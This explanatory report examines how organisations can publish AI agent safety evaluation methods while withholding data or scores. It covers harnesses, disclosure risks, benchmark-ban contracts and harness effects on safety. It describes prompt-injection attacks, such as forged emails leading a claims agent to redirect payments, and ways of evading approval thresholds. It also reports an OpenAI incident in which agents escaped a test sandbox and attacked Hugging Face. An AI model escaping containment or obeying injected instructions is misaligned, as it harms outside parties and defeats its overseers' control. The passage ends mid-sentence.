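# Publishing agent-safety evaluation methods when the results cannot be released

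## What an evaluation of a deployed agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system, that let it carry out a task over many steps. A deployed agent does this in an organisation's real work, where a mistake can cost somebody money or expose a private document. The most realistic tests tend to use records the organisation holds, which often belong to its customers, and the results depend on local tools, permissions and traffic. Some organisations therefore publish the evaluation method, meaning the written procedure for building tests, running them and scoring the outcome, but withhold the data and the scores. How useful such a method-only release is depends a good deal on which parts of the evaluation are missing.

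The following example, including its numbers, is fictitious. A software vendor runs a claims-handling agent for several insurers. The agent reads the claim file, looks up the policy, writes to the claimant and pays claims below a set amount. The vendor counts unsafe actions, such as making a payment that nobody authorised or sending a medical report to the claimant's former husband.

### The agent and the record it leaves

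A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns the text into action. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, enforces permissions, and retries steps that fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. In the security tests of *AgentCanary* (2026), changing only the harness moved a model's result by up to 15 points.

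A score therefore describes a whole configuration, called the system under test. *IB2* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a method for measuring AI systems on business tasks, defines this system by eight items: the model, the route by which a provider serves it, numerical precision, reasoning effort, the limits on what a request may contain, the tools, the required output format and the harness. Two configurations that differ only in the serving route are different systems under this definition, and a score for one does not transfer to the other. By the same reasoning, a vendor with five insurers, each with its own payment limit and approval rules, has five systems under test, even if all five run on one model.

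While the agent works, the harness can store a trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, called and changed. For one claim, the trace might show that the agent opened the file, fetched the policy, read an email about a new bank account, changed the account and paid. The trace is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tester looking for unsafe payments needs both, because the ledger shows that money moved but only the trace shows whether the agent checked who was asking.

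### From a claim to a score

A test set is a collection of particular tasks, files and expected outcomes. One case in the vendor's set might be a claim in which a stranger writes from an unfamiliar address and asks for the payout to go to a new account. The expected outcome is that the agent pays nothing and refers the file to a person. The vendor could take the case from a real claim or write a synthetic item, which has the form of a real case but contains no real data.

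A fixed rule in code, a language model or a person then grades each attempt. A rule works when the condition is precise. In Anthropic's illustration of a customer-service agent, code checks that the agent called the identity-verification tool and that the refund did not exceed 100. An LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's output or trace, decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The insurers' vendor would probably want a similar split, with a rule to check the payment limit and an LLM judge or a human reader to decide whether a letter gave away more than it should.

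LLM judges can be less reliable on some kinds of output than on others. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks, compared its main LLM judge with human raters on 48 outputs. The two rankings agreed fairly well on the 24 text outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the correlation on the 24 visual outputs was −0.26. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and the judge was grading document quality, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge would spot an unsafe action. It does suggest that a judge's grades deserve little trust until someone has checked the judge against human raters.

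Turning per-case grades into a score also requires a rule for how many times to run each case and how to combine the results, because agents do not behave the same way every time. Suppose the claims agent handles a suspicious email safely in 95% of attempts. If the evaluation runs the case once, the agent fails it 5% of the time. If the evaluation runs the case ten times and records a failure when any attempt goes wrong, the same agent fails about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), provided the attempts are independent.

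Anthropic's engineers use pass^k for the chance that all k attempts succeed, and they recommend it for agents where consistency is essential. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits a coding tool, where one working solution may be enough, but the claims agent would score practically 100% on it over ten attempts. A rate of unsafe actions is hard to interpret without the rule for counting attempts, which is part of the method.

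What counts as part of the method depends partly on definition. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) lists four groups of choices that an evaluation protocol fixes: the task set, the metrics, the configuration of the runs and the plan for analysing them. For questions of disclosure, it is more useful to separate the tasks from the protocol, since a company can publish how it builds its tasks without releasing them.

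### Publishing one part without another

Researchers have already separated nearly all the parts of an evaluation, so that some can be published and others kept private. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in corporate cyber defence, lets a company combine the public test software and grading criteria with a private test set containing its own data and expected answers. The company can run the LLM judges on its own machines, so that confidential material never leaves them, and its private results stay out of the public comparison. For *RealClawBench* (2026), researchers turned employees' sessions with an agent into 281 task packages. They released the packages after removing or replacing private names, paths and accounts, but did not release the raw logs.

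Evaluators can also release scores without per-case grades. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of privacy protection for agents that operate a screen, has a private portion on which outsiders can have a model tested. They receive only aggregate metrics, with no screenshots, traces or predictions for individual cases. Evaluators can also withhold details that identify the system under test. Stenstrom and colleagues publish a score for a model on a route whose provider they do not name, because the provider's terms prohibit benchmarking. They acknowledge that this leaves the entry under-identified by their own definition.

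These projects measure capability or, in GUIGuard-Bench's case, privacy protection. None of them counts harmful actions in a live business. But a safety test has the same parts, and the vendor could likewise publish some without the others, such as its grading rules without the claims, or a rate of unsafe actions without the traces behind it.

### Unrun methods, private scores and private data

"We publish our method and not our data" can describe three quite different situations.

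A published method may not have been run yet. The vendor might publish a careful plan for counting unauthorised payments before testing any claims, in which case it has no results to withhold. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) presents an "early-stage" framework for a portable evaluation contract. Readers of such a proposal should look for evidence of a completed run before asking where the results are. A document can also describe a method that was only partly run. Stenstrom and colleagues report two places where their written specification goes beyond what they ran.

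In other cases, an organisation has run the method but withheld the scores. AWS's *Evaluating AI agents*, a February 2026 blog post from Amazon's cloud division, is close to a pure example. To test Amazon's shopping assistant, teams had language models generate cases from historical logs of tool calls. For the customer-service agent, they took anonymised past queries, paired each with the correct intent, and had a language model play the customer. The framework's metrics range from the accuracy of tool selection to the harmfulness of responses, but the accounts of these agents include no values for any of them. The post also promotes Amazon's own testing product, and readers have only the company's account of how the tests went. Most of the metrics concern quality of service, but a company could withhold a safety result, such as a rate of unauthorised payments, in the same way.

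In the remaining situation, the scores are public and only the data are private. Zhong and colleagues recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from sessions at an AI startup with more than 100 employees and reduced them to 852. They do not release the tasks, which contain internal business content, and they describe the construction and evaluation protocol as their reusable contribution. However, they also publish scores for 32 combinations of harness and model on a hand-audited subset of 120 tasks; the best score is 0.663. Stenstrom and colleagues likewise withhold their 128 tasks, state that "the procedure is the artifact, not the corpus", and report scores for eleven systems.

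Both are capability benchmarks, so a score of 0.663 for office work does not measure how often an agent would pay the wrong person. The same arrangement could still be used for safety, with the vendor publishing its rate of unsafe actions without releasing any claim files.

A method-only release publishes an evaluation method without scores, either because the method has not been run or because the scores are private. A benchmark with public scores and private data is not a method-only release, and it cannot serve as a precedent for withholding scores. The documents published in the two method-only cases can be identical, so an outsider cannot tell whether results exist unless the publisher states that the tests took place, on what system and when.

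### Why organisations end up with results they cannot share

Organisations would have less to withhold if they could test their agents on public tasks, but most don't seem to. Little is public about how companies build and test deployed agents, so the few studies with direct access are especially important. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in production or in a final pilot. Fifteen of them (75%) evaluated without a benchmark set, which the paper defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions), user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own sets, one from scratch with expert labels and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Such sets are hard to reuse elsewhere because the tasks are specific to the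 domain.

The interviews partly explain why. Regulated fields lack public data, so teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A provider of automated communication services had different tools and localised dialogue for each client, which made a standard benchmark infeasible. Another team automates the work of obtaining insurance approvals for clinicians, a task similar to the invented claims agent's. It received feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

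The sample of twenty teams is small and not random. Pan and colleagues used snowball sampling, starting with large technology companies in their own professional network and widening the circle from there. Most of the teams are in the Americas. The researchers present their findings as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence, which seems right. The 75% shows little more than that working without a benchmark set was common among the teams they could reach between April and November 2025.

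Their separate online survey provides less evidence than its 306 responses suggest, because they kept only the 86 about deployed systems and every question was optional. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review and 52% used an LLM judge. Fewer than 30 answered the question about data, and 69% of those had agents that retrieve confidential or sensitive material.

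The interviews matter for disclosure because a team that tests through A/B comparisons and customer feedback has no portable test set to release. Its findings are deployment results, meaning they come from the agent's real use or from tests on the organisation's own data. The procedure may be the only part of the evaluation that the team can easily share.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a capability benchmark that draws on tasks from seven companies, reports weaker evaluation practices among younger firms. Its questionnaire went to 50 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026, and 27 responded. Seven of the 27 had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied on small sets of model answers inspected by hand, and only three had structured test data with automated grading. Seventeen reported low confidence that a new model version or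 a changed prompt had improved their product.

These shares are not a reliable guide to the industry, because companies from an accelerator probably test less formally than a bank or a large insurer would, and nearly half of those invited did not reply. The survey concerned product quality more than safety; four companies named safety or compliance risks among their main technical challenges. At least some of these firms have no evaluation criteria, and so have no method to publish, regardless of confidentiality. The questionnaire asked whether companies would share anonymised test data, but the published summary gives no figures for their answers.

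## Which reasons for confidentiality cover which parts of an evaluation

An organisation that withholds deployment results may be protecting its customers, its security, its test material, its contracts or its sales. Each of these reasons covers only some parts of an evaluation, because a claim file, a trace, a rate of unsafe actions and a grading rule reveal different information. A vendor with good reason to keep its claim files private still needs a separate reason to withhold its rate of unsafe actions.

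### Personal data and client secrets

The privacy argument applies when the vendor owes a person or business confidentiality and a reader of the release could learn something about them. Both conditions hold for the raw sessions of the insurers' claims agent. The trace of a single claim might contain a diagnosis, a bank account number and the amount the insurer pays without review. A test set built from real claims contains much the same material. Removing the names helps, but the details of an unusual accident can still identify the claimant, and the law sets its own standards for when redaction is enough.

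An evaluation's method usually discloses nothing confidential. For example, a reader learns nothing about any claimant from a rule that the agent must verify identity before it changes a bank account. The exception is a method that copies a client's own rules, such as its payment limit, in which case the vendor can replace the figure with a placeholder.

Aggregates fall somewhere in between. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), the standard contract of a company that sells AI coding agents, define customer data as whatever customers submit plus the output they get back, which would cover most of a trace. They exclude anonymised or aggregated performance data, as long as it identifies no user and contains none of the customer's confidential information. Cognition may use that data for "internal analytics and business purposes", but the clause does not mention publication. Still,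 under terms like these, a total isn't confidential merely because it came from confidential sessions. It matters whether someone could identify a client from it.

### How a total can expose one client

Published totals can sometimes reveal a single client's results. Suppose the vendor reports 30 unsafe actions in 2,000 sessions for the first quarter, or 1.5%, with no session containing more than one. One insurer then leaves and asks the vendor to remove its records, and the vendor restates the quarter as 18 in 1,800, or 1.0%. Although neither figure names a client, anyone who knows which insurer left can subtract one from the other and find 12 unsafe actions in 200 sessions, a rate of 6%. The insurer's competitors can then quote that rate, even though the insurer may simply have had harder claims.

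Leaving out the counts would not necessarily hide the insurer's rate. A reader who sees only 1.5% and 1.0%, and knows that the departed insurer accounted for a tenth of the sessions, can solve 1.5 = (0.9 × 1.0) + (0.1 × r) and again get r = 6. Clients also have inside knowledge, so if the vendor had only two, each could subtract its own sessions from the total and work out the other's rate. The calculation works only if both figures cover the same period and use the same counting rule. Comparing the first quarter with the second would mix the effect of the insurer's departure with everything else that had changed.

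There are three common remedies, and each costs some precision.

A minimum group size rule bars publishing any figure that covers fewer than, say, 500 sessions. Both totals in the example pass, but the 200-session difference between them does not. The rule therefore has to cover every group that a reader can form by subtraction, so the vendor could not restate the quarter's figure after losing one small client. The vendor can still publish the exact 1.5%, but outsiders do not learn that this client's rate was four times as high, which may be the most useful safety finding in the data.

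Rounding makes the published figures less precise. If the vendor rounds unsafe actions to the nearest ten, it publishes 30 and 20. The true counts could be from 25 to 34 and from 15 to 24, so readers can work out only that the departed client had between 1 and 19 unsafe actions, a rate of 0.5% to 9.5%. The drawback is that readers also know only that the original rate was between 1.25% and 1.7%, and the restated rate looks like 1.1%. Rounding to the nearest ten would do little to protect a client with 120 unsafe actions, since a reader could still work out that number to within nine.

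The vendor can also add a random number to each count before publishing it. If this noise has a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two published counts has a standard deviation of about 7 (5 × √2). A reader who subtracts one from the other and gets 12 can conclude only that the client's true count was probably between 0 and 26, or up to 13% of its sessions. The noise affects the total less, because a count of 30 already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (√30), which the noise raises to about 7.4. In a deployment with 3,000 unsafe actions, noise of that size would hardly matter.

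If the vendor draws new noise each time it republishes the same figure, readers can average the noise away. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 also does not protect every possible client. A client with 200 sessions could in principle have had 200 unsafe ones, and noise large enough to hide any such contribution would obscure a total of 30.

Privacy can justify withholding an exact total when there are few clients, when the vendor releases totals repeatedly, or when readers are already well informed. In a larger deployment, the vendor can usually publish a less precise figure, so privacy alone is a poor reason to publish no figure.

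### Weaknesses that attackers could use

Suppose the claims agent still obeys a particular kind of forged email. If an attacker could learn the trick from the release and use it before the vendor fixes the agent, publication would help cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Traces of successful attacks clearly pose this risk, since each contains wording that worked. The hostile cases in the test set also pose it.

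An overall success rate is much less useful to the attacker, who still has to work out which email to write. A breakdown by type of attack can be more dangerous. If the vendor reported that forged changes of bank account succeeded in 40% of attempts and forged invoices in 1%, the attacker would know which to try first. Parts of the method can also help, because an attacker who knows that the agent refers every payment above £2,000 to a person will ask for £1,900 to avoid that check.

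The security argument also weakens over time. Once the vendor has repaired the fault everywhere the agent runs and checked that close variants of the attack fail, the old traces are mostly of historical interest, though they may still contain private data. Security is a reason to delay release, and a vendor that relies on it should be able to say what would end the delay.

### Contamination

Contamination is the inflation of a score because test material was in the model's training data or because the agent could find it during the test. Public tasks tend to end up in both places, so contamination is a good reason to keep a reusable test set private, along with any traces that reproduce its tasks and answers. It doesn't justify withholding the score, because the score contains no tasks.

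The risk that developers will train their agents on the test is a weak reason to withhold the method. A developer could use the published procedure to generate practice cases, but an agent that learned from them to refuse forged emails in general would have improved. Its score would be misleading only if it had learned the quirks of the generator. Nor does this risk justify withholding the rate of unsafe actions in last quarter's real sessions, unless the vendor plans to reuse those sessions as a test.

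Tasks can lose their freshness even when they are kept from the public, because every run sends them to whoever serves the model. For IB2, Stenstrom and colleagues admitted only services eligible for zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the requests. Their private tasks use synthetic business documents, so customer privacy cannot be the main reason for keeping them private. They had also held some tasks in reserve but used them up in the published comparison, so they have no unseen tasks on which to confirm one of their main findings, that four of the seven task groups no longer distinguish between the leading systems.

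### Contracts that forbid publishing results

A contract can oblige a vendor to stay silent even when publication would harm nobody, but only if the vendor promised someone not to disclose something that the release would reveal. What the contract covers depends largely on its exact wording and on who made the promise.

The best-known promise of this kind is the ban on publishing benchmark results, or DeWitt clause, which began in database licences. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, developed a benchmark with two colleagues, ran it on several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt told Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, that Oracle's Larry Ellison phoned DeWitt's department chair and demanded that he be fired. The university kept him, and vendors soon added the clause to their licences. This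 is one participant's memory twenty years later, but Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), a post by a data company that was dropping its own ban, gives the same origin. It adds that the clause is a primary reason so many published comparisons don't name the systems.

*The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) reports that by 2003 Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all forbade benchmarks they had not sanctioned. Microsoft's SQL Server licence, quoted in Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, required customers to get written approval before disclosing results to any third party.

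Vendors have a respectable argument for such clauses. Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post for the database company PlanetScale, points out that people often run benchmarks badly, sometimes on purpose, and that server location, workload and machine type can materially change the result. PlanetScale nonetheless dropped its ban and now lets testers publish if they disclose everything needed to replicate the benchmark and accept that PlanetScale may test their products in return. Databricks had adopted a similar reciprocal clause in 2021, as the database blog Small Datum (2021) describes. AWS (2026) sets nearly the same conditions in its service terms but treats observations from tests of pre-release services as confidential.

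These permissions are hard to use for anyone with private test data. If the claims vendor benchmarked an AWS service on its insurers' files, it could publish the score only with "all information necessary to replicate" the test, which would include the files. The rate of unsafe actions by the vendor's own agent might not count as a benchmark of AWS, but a comparison of two AWS-hosted models inside that agent probably would.

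AI companies' bans take several forms. Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025) forbids customers to use its models for benchmarking, and Cohere (2026) kept the ban in its July update. Cognition forbids customers to publish benchmarks or performance information but does not expressly forbid the tests. The *Terms of Service* of Luma, which sells AI video generation, have a similar ban on publishing and also forbid security tests, so a safety tester could breach them before having anything to publish. Clauses like Cognition's bind the customer, so the company that wrote the clause can waive it and cannot cite it as a reason for not publishing results itself.

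Outright bans on benchmarking may be less common than the most quoted figure suggests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the terms of nine AI providers and counted six that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere did so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, in language that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The six are better described as providers whose terms might deter a tester. Testers have some reason to be cautious, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

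*Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on independent tests of health chatbots, notes that a breach of terms is generally a matter of civil contract law. But a platform can still close the account, send a cease-and-desist letter or sue. If the claims vendor's account were closed, it could lose the model its product runs on. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, but one condition they suggest is non-commercial intent, which a company testing its own product would struggle to show.

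On 31 August and 7 September 2026, Stenstrom and colleagues reviewed the public terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, the model broker OpenRouter and the other providers behind their results. They found an express prohibition only in the terms of one provider, which they call Provider P and do not name. They also published no raw output, made no claim about Provider P's performance as a provider, and committed to naming it only with written permission. The model it served scored 68.27, while the same weights had scored 26.12 on DeepInfra and 62.25 on CoreWeave.

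This review is compatible with Abraham and Bucknall's. Stenstrom and colleagues were looking for explicit prohibitions, so they did not count the competing-product clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that private order forms may override the public terms. Removing Provider P's name is a little odd as a remedy, because the provider's terms prohibit benchmarking itself, but it does spare the provider a public comparison. The case is a narrow precedent for withholding, because the contract kept only one provider's name and the raw output from readers, and the score was still published.

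### Commercial interest

Commercial interest is the broadest reason for confidentiality because it can cover every part of an evaluation. A company may expect to lose more than it gains from publication, since rivals could copy the evaluation or quote the failures it found. If so, the company has a reason to withhold the test set and method, which it paid to develop, the traces, which show how the harness works, and bad scores, which reduce sales.

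The argument that confidentiality protects know-how applies most strongly to the method. A company that publishes its method but withholds its score has largely set that argument aside, and its remaining reason is mostly concern about how the score would look to buyers.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, made nearly the opposite choice, publishing scores but withholding part of the method. The paper describes a control layer that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, needs a simulation first, requires human approval or must be blocked. Wang tested it on 24 scenario templates, each replayed in four kinds of software environment, for a total of 96 traces. The paper omits the full list of scenarios, the exact policy thresholds, the weights of a simple baseline scoring rule, and the decision rules for particular connectors.

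Wang's stated aim is to permit scrutiny without turning the benchmark into "an implementation playbook". That could mean a playbook for imitators or for people trying to get around the controls. Wang doesn't mention attackers and describes the paper as suitable for "buyer review", so the concern seems more likely to be commercial. Security would have been the better argument for hiding the thresholds.

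The published aggregates are fairly detailed. The control layer made the expected decision in all 96 traces, compared with 58.3% for a set of fixed rules and 37.5% for the simple scoring rule. Its accuracy fell to 87.5% when Wang removed information about where an action sends data and whose account it uses, and to 91.7% when Wang instead removed information about whether an approval could stop the action. Wang also reports that the records expected from the different environments were only 51.6% complete, because some environments allow little more than observation after the fact.

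These tests measure a control mechanism on constructed cases, so they do not show how often a deployed agent does harm. Without the missing parts, outsiders cannot tell whether a perfect score means that the rules are good or that somebody wrote the scenarios to fit them, or whether the baseline was a fair comparison. The fall to 87.5% comes from 12 traces, which may be just three templates repeated in four environments. But the paper does show that a company can publish totals while protecting its scenarios and thresholds.

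### Withholding even the total

The strongest case for withholding an aggregate safety score combines privacy with incentives. A vendor with five clients risks exposing one of them if it keeps publishing exact rates, and blurring the figures enough to prevent that would strip small counts of much of their meaning. Outsiders may misread even an exact rate, because it depends on local conditions. Publishing the rate could also affect how hard the company looks for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessments at leading AI companies, warns that media backlash over reported incidents could lead developers to obscure safety information and assessors to soften their conclusions.

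Suppose one of the vendor's engineers adds a check for letters that reveal too much, and the recorded rate rises from 1.5% to 3%. The test has improved, and the agent is no more dangerous than before. But if the rate is public, the sales department has a reason to oppose the check. On this view, keeping an accurate rate private prevents more harm than publishing a flattering one, because the engineers can count every problem they find and repair more of them.

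A vendor with a terrible score can give the same reasons for confidentiality as any other vendor, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. There are grounds for suspicion. The DeWitt clause followed an embarrassing result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Facebook cited privacy when it restricted researchers' access to data, while it gave private companies less restricted data for free, which is hard to explain if privacy was the only reason. Outside evaluators do not automatically solve the problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that AI companies usually control the terms of such work. Even evaluations they do not pay for can come with limits on reporting.

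A vendor's silence about its safety score is more suspicious when confidentiality rarely prevents publication. Suppose half of all vendors have good scores and half have bad ones. Confidentiality prevents 60% of each group from publishing, and the rest publish only if their score is good. Of every 100 vendors, 30 with good scores and 50 with bad ones stay silent, so a silent vendor has a 62.5% chance of having a bad score. If confidentiality prevented only 10% of each group from publishing, that chance would be about 91%. These numbers are invented, and real scores don't fall into just two categories.

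The incentive argument also applies to good scores. A vendor that believes a public rate would corrupt its testing should withhold a rate of 0.1% as firmly as one of 6%. If it publishes the rate in good quarters and withholds it in others, it can no longer use that argument. The vendor would be more believable if it had committed, before running the tests, either to publish the result or to withhold it, whatever it was.

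## When a score loses its meaning outside the deployment

A vendor can also argue that its safety score should stay private because the number would mean little to anyone else. This argument would apply even if every claimant, insurer and model provider had agreed to publication. It runs as follows:

1. An agent's rate of unsafe actions depends on the whole system under test and on the mix of requests that reach it.
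2. A reader outside the organisation has neither that system nor those requests.
3. Such a reader will take the score as a guide to some other system, and it will mislead them.
4. The vendor should therefore not publish the score.

A good deal of evidence supports the first step, although much of it comes from capability benchmarks and the size of the effect varies enormously. The later steps are more doubtful.

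### What a score describes

Stenstrom and colleagues define the system under test by eight components, S = ⟨m, r, p, e, Ω, T, C, H⟩. The right-hand column below applies each component to the invented claims agent.

| Symbol | Component | In the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model, including its exact revision | The version of the language model that reads the claims |
| r | The serving route, with automatic switching to other providers turned off | The company whose servers run the model |
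| p | The numerical precision at which the provider runs the model | For example 8-bit numbers, which are cheaper to compute with but less exact |
| e | The reasoning-effort setting | How long the model works on a claim before it acts |
| Ω | The limits on context, length of reply, images and tool calls | How many photographs of a damaged car fit into one request |
| T | The implementation of the tools | The code behind "change bank account", and any checks inside it |
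| C | The output format that the system enforces | Whether a payment instruction must name the payee in a fixed field |
| H | The harness | Prompts, memory, retries and approval rules |

The limits in Ω are those the evaluators observe, which may be tighter than those the provider advertises. A product that sends text to one model and images to another counts as a set of such systems, plus a rule, fixed before the test, that assigns each task to one of them.

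The single letter H covers several parts of the harness that matter separately for safety. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight parts. They separate the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach, from the permission rules, which determine what it may do within those limits without asking. If the claims agent pays a fraudster through the insurer's ordinary payment system, the permission rules have failed, even though the sandbox has worked. If a vendor reported only "security controls", readers could not tell which of the two it had. The evidence for this division comes from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat its extension to other work as a hypothesis.

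The definition leaves out the requests the agent receives. Stenstrom and colleagues measure how S performs on a fixed set of tasks, but the claims agent's tasks are not fixed, because claimants write whatever they like. The agent's rate of unsafe actions also depends on things absent from the tests, such as a live database, several users at once and employees who approve payments.

### How far a harness can move the result

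*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on questions from four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The first had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, the second used several agents, and the third, map-reduce, split each question among workers and combined their answers. Gringras preregistered the main analysis and scored 60,112 responses.

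Averaged over models and benchmarks, two of the harnesses each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance to count as practically equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or roughly one fewer safe answer in every 14.

At least part of the map-reduce effect seems to be an unintended result of how the questions were split up. Many were multiple choice, and the splitting step tended to drop the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained option markers, but no worker position received the markers in more than five. Without the options, the workers were answering open questions, and changing the format alone can shift a score by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical items. Part of that shift comes from grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while an LLM judge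 graded the open ones.

The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse under map-reduce, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Readers therefore cannot use a harness's average effect to correct a particular model's score.

These benchmarks grade answers, so the failures they measure are milder than a payment to the wrong person. Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the main tool for building the test software, although the map-reduce finding held when Gringras left it out. The results support Gringras's conclusion that each configuration should be tested, since a bare model's score may not carry over to a product.

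*AgentCanary*, whose 15-point harness effect came up earlier, is closer to a deployed agent. Its 496 seed tasks give agents working tools, inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts, and its graders read the whole trace. They score separately whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the attack and whether it finished the legitimate task. Separate scores are useful here because an agent can avoid harm without noticing the attack. If the claims agent obeys a forged email and the harness happens to block the payment, the agent gets a clean harm score, but the payment would go through in a harness without the block.

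Capability benchmarks show harness effects of similar or greater size. Zhong and colleagues tested models on a benchmark that recreates office tasks from employees' sessions. Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 under three harnesses but 0.458 under a fourth, Hermes, and two other Claude models also did worse under Hermes. Based on the traces, the researchers suspect that the models and the harness fit poorly. The Claude models tend to explore their surroundings, run scripts and repair their own mistakes, while Hermes more often stopped such actions through approval checks, passed the blocked work to subtasks or cut off long traces before the agent had written its file.

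Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in these tests, and none of the scores measures safety. But approval checks are a safety control, and those that spoiled the office work might also have prevented unsafe actions. A harness could plausibly lower a system's capability score while raising its safety score, so readers can't infer a safety result from a capability result, even for the same system.

Some of the larger ratios in this literature rest on few cases. Gertler and colleagues cite a 50-task test of mobile-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) under one harness and six (12%) under another, a sixfold difference. They also cite a test of reproducing published research in which GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks under a general harness and 21.5% under one built for that kind of task.

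### The hundredfold fall at OpenAI

The largest reported effect of a harness on safety comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, its agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same test. Gertler and colleagues report that a model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task's scope can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt.

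The figure comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which gives it twice. In one passage, the propensity falls "over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. In a later passage, it falls to less than 1% of the baseline with the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That baseline is the propensity under the lighter, more generic kind of system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

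This number has several limitations. OpenAI describes the Codex result as preliminary, and both passages state how far the propensity "can" drop, which may not be the typical drop. The harness and the system prompt changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Both passages give a ratio without the underlying rates or the number of runs. Falls from 50% to 0.5% and from 0.1% to 0.001% are both hundredfold, but after the first an agent would still attack outside systems in one run out of 200. OpenAI ran the tests itself, shortly after an embarrassing incident, and had an obvious interest in showing that its products were safer than its research models. Gertler and colleagues add that one evaluation doesn't establish a general multiplier for safety.

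Even if the effect were much smaller, readers could learn little about the product from a score measured in the research setting. This supports the first premise but complicates the conclusion, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in the research setting, without the production safeguards. A reader with only the product's score would have learned almost nothing about that danger, while a reader with only the research score would have thought the product far worse than it was. Both scores are informative if each is labeled with its configuration.

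### The same weights on different servers

Readers are likely to overlook the serving route because providers advertise the same model under the same name. The scores mentioned earlier, 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave, came from the same weights in runs two days apart in July 2026. Stenstrom and colleagues later made a third run through Provider P.

An audit after the first two runs found a limit on each route. DeepInfra's route accepted at most four images per request, but the test needed up to thirteen. CoreWeave's route cut off output at exactly 32,768 tokens (the word fragments a model generates), although the provider advertised a maximum of 262,144. Provider P passed all the checks before its run.

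The comparison has weaknesses, most of which the researchers state themselves. They ran each configuration once, so chance accounts for an unknown share of the gaps. They completed their set of checks only on 13 August, after the first two runs, so their explanation for those scores is retrospective. The requests are also deliberately demanding, and an agent that sends short texts might never reach either limit.

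The image limit cannot explain all of DeepInfra's low score either. It affects two of the seven equally weighted task groups in the researchers' scheme, so it could lower the score by at most 200/7, or about 29 points. DeepInfra trails CoreWeave by about 36 points, so other causes must account for at least 7 of them. The difference was smaller in a separate comparison in the same paper, where one model at one declared precision scored 77.38 through one serving arrangement and 82.54 through another. The interval for that difference was 0.11 to 10.60, but the harness version also changed between the two.

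Stenstrom and colleagues give zero for a missing response, so a provider that rejects requests lowers the score. Rejections could instead improve a safety score. If a provider rejected every claim file with more than four photographs, the claims agent could not pay any of those claims to the wrong person. Its rate of unsafe actions per claim would probably fall, and it would look safer because it had done less work.

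### One set of scenarios in two environments

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea dealt with this problem in a joint test of data leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes twelve routine tasks, six written by each institute, in which an agent handles sensitive material and nobody attacks the agent. In one, the agent summarises a meeting for all who attended, and its notes mention that one side is considering suing the other.

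The institutes agreed on the scenarios, the grading criteria and three unnamed models, then built their test environments independently. Singapore mostly used imitation tools or tools on its own machines, while Korea connected some agents to live services. In Singapore's tests, a language model playing the user took turns talking with the agent, while in Korea's the agent had to call the simulated user as a tool. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model, for 720 runs in all. The percentages below are the shares of runs in which the agent met every safety criterion or every correctness criterion.

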